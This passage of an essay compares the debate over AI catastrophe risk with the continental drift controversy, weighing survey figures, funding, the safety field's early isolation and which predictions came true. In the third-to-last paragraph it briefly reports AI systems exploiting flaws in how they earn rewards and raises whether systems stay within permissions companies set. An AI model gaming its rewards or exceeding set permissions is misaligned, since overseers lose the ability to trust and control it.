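| Opponents neglected their evidence | The worried side ignored observations that count against a catastrophe | Mainstream researchers ignored observations that count in favour of one |
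| They predicted better | AI behaved as sceptics said it would, where worried researchers had said otherwise | AI behaved as worried researchers said it would, where the mainstream had said otherwise |

The first reading treats sceptics of AI catastrophe as a minority, which they may not be. Field found that 42% of AI experts agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. When Responsible AI UK asked researchers about their concerns, 5.1% of the answers were about hype, while Portfolio reports 3% for existential risk in what seems to be the same survey. The sceptics' view also gets a hearing, since it has a supporter in the White House. The reading is more plausible for a sceptic inside an AI safety charity, whose salary may come from a donor who thinks she is wrong. The donors' money is a reason to look closely at the research it pays for, but it doesn't settle whether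 that research is right, just as the Koch foundation's money didn't settle whether the thermometers were accurate.

The second reading fits the years before about 2020 better than the present, when more than 30 countries nominate advisers to a report on AI risk. Another difficulty is that the isolation was partly deliberate. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the field's founders wanted to work quietly because public attention might start a race to build superintelligence. Wegener, by contrast, wrote a book and revised it several times in reply to his critics.

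AI safety researchers can point to some predictions that came true, such as that AI systems might exploit flaws in how they earn rewards. But a prediction should count as vindication only if it was specific and the other side expected something different. One good test would be whether companies manage to keep capable systems within the permissions the companies set, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect such restrictions to work.

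The drifters' victory was also less complete than the popular story suggests. Trefil notes that plate tectonics was not Wegener's theory, although both have moving continents, and that parts of Wegener's version were false. AI safety researchers could be right in the same limited way. Sempere points out that many of the original arguments were about AI designs quite unlike today's neural networks, and he isn't sure which of the old worries still apply. If AI turns out to be dangerous for reasons neither side expected, both will be able to claim they were partly right.
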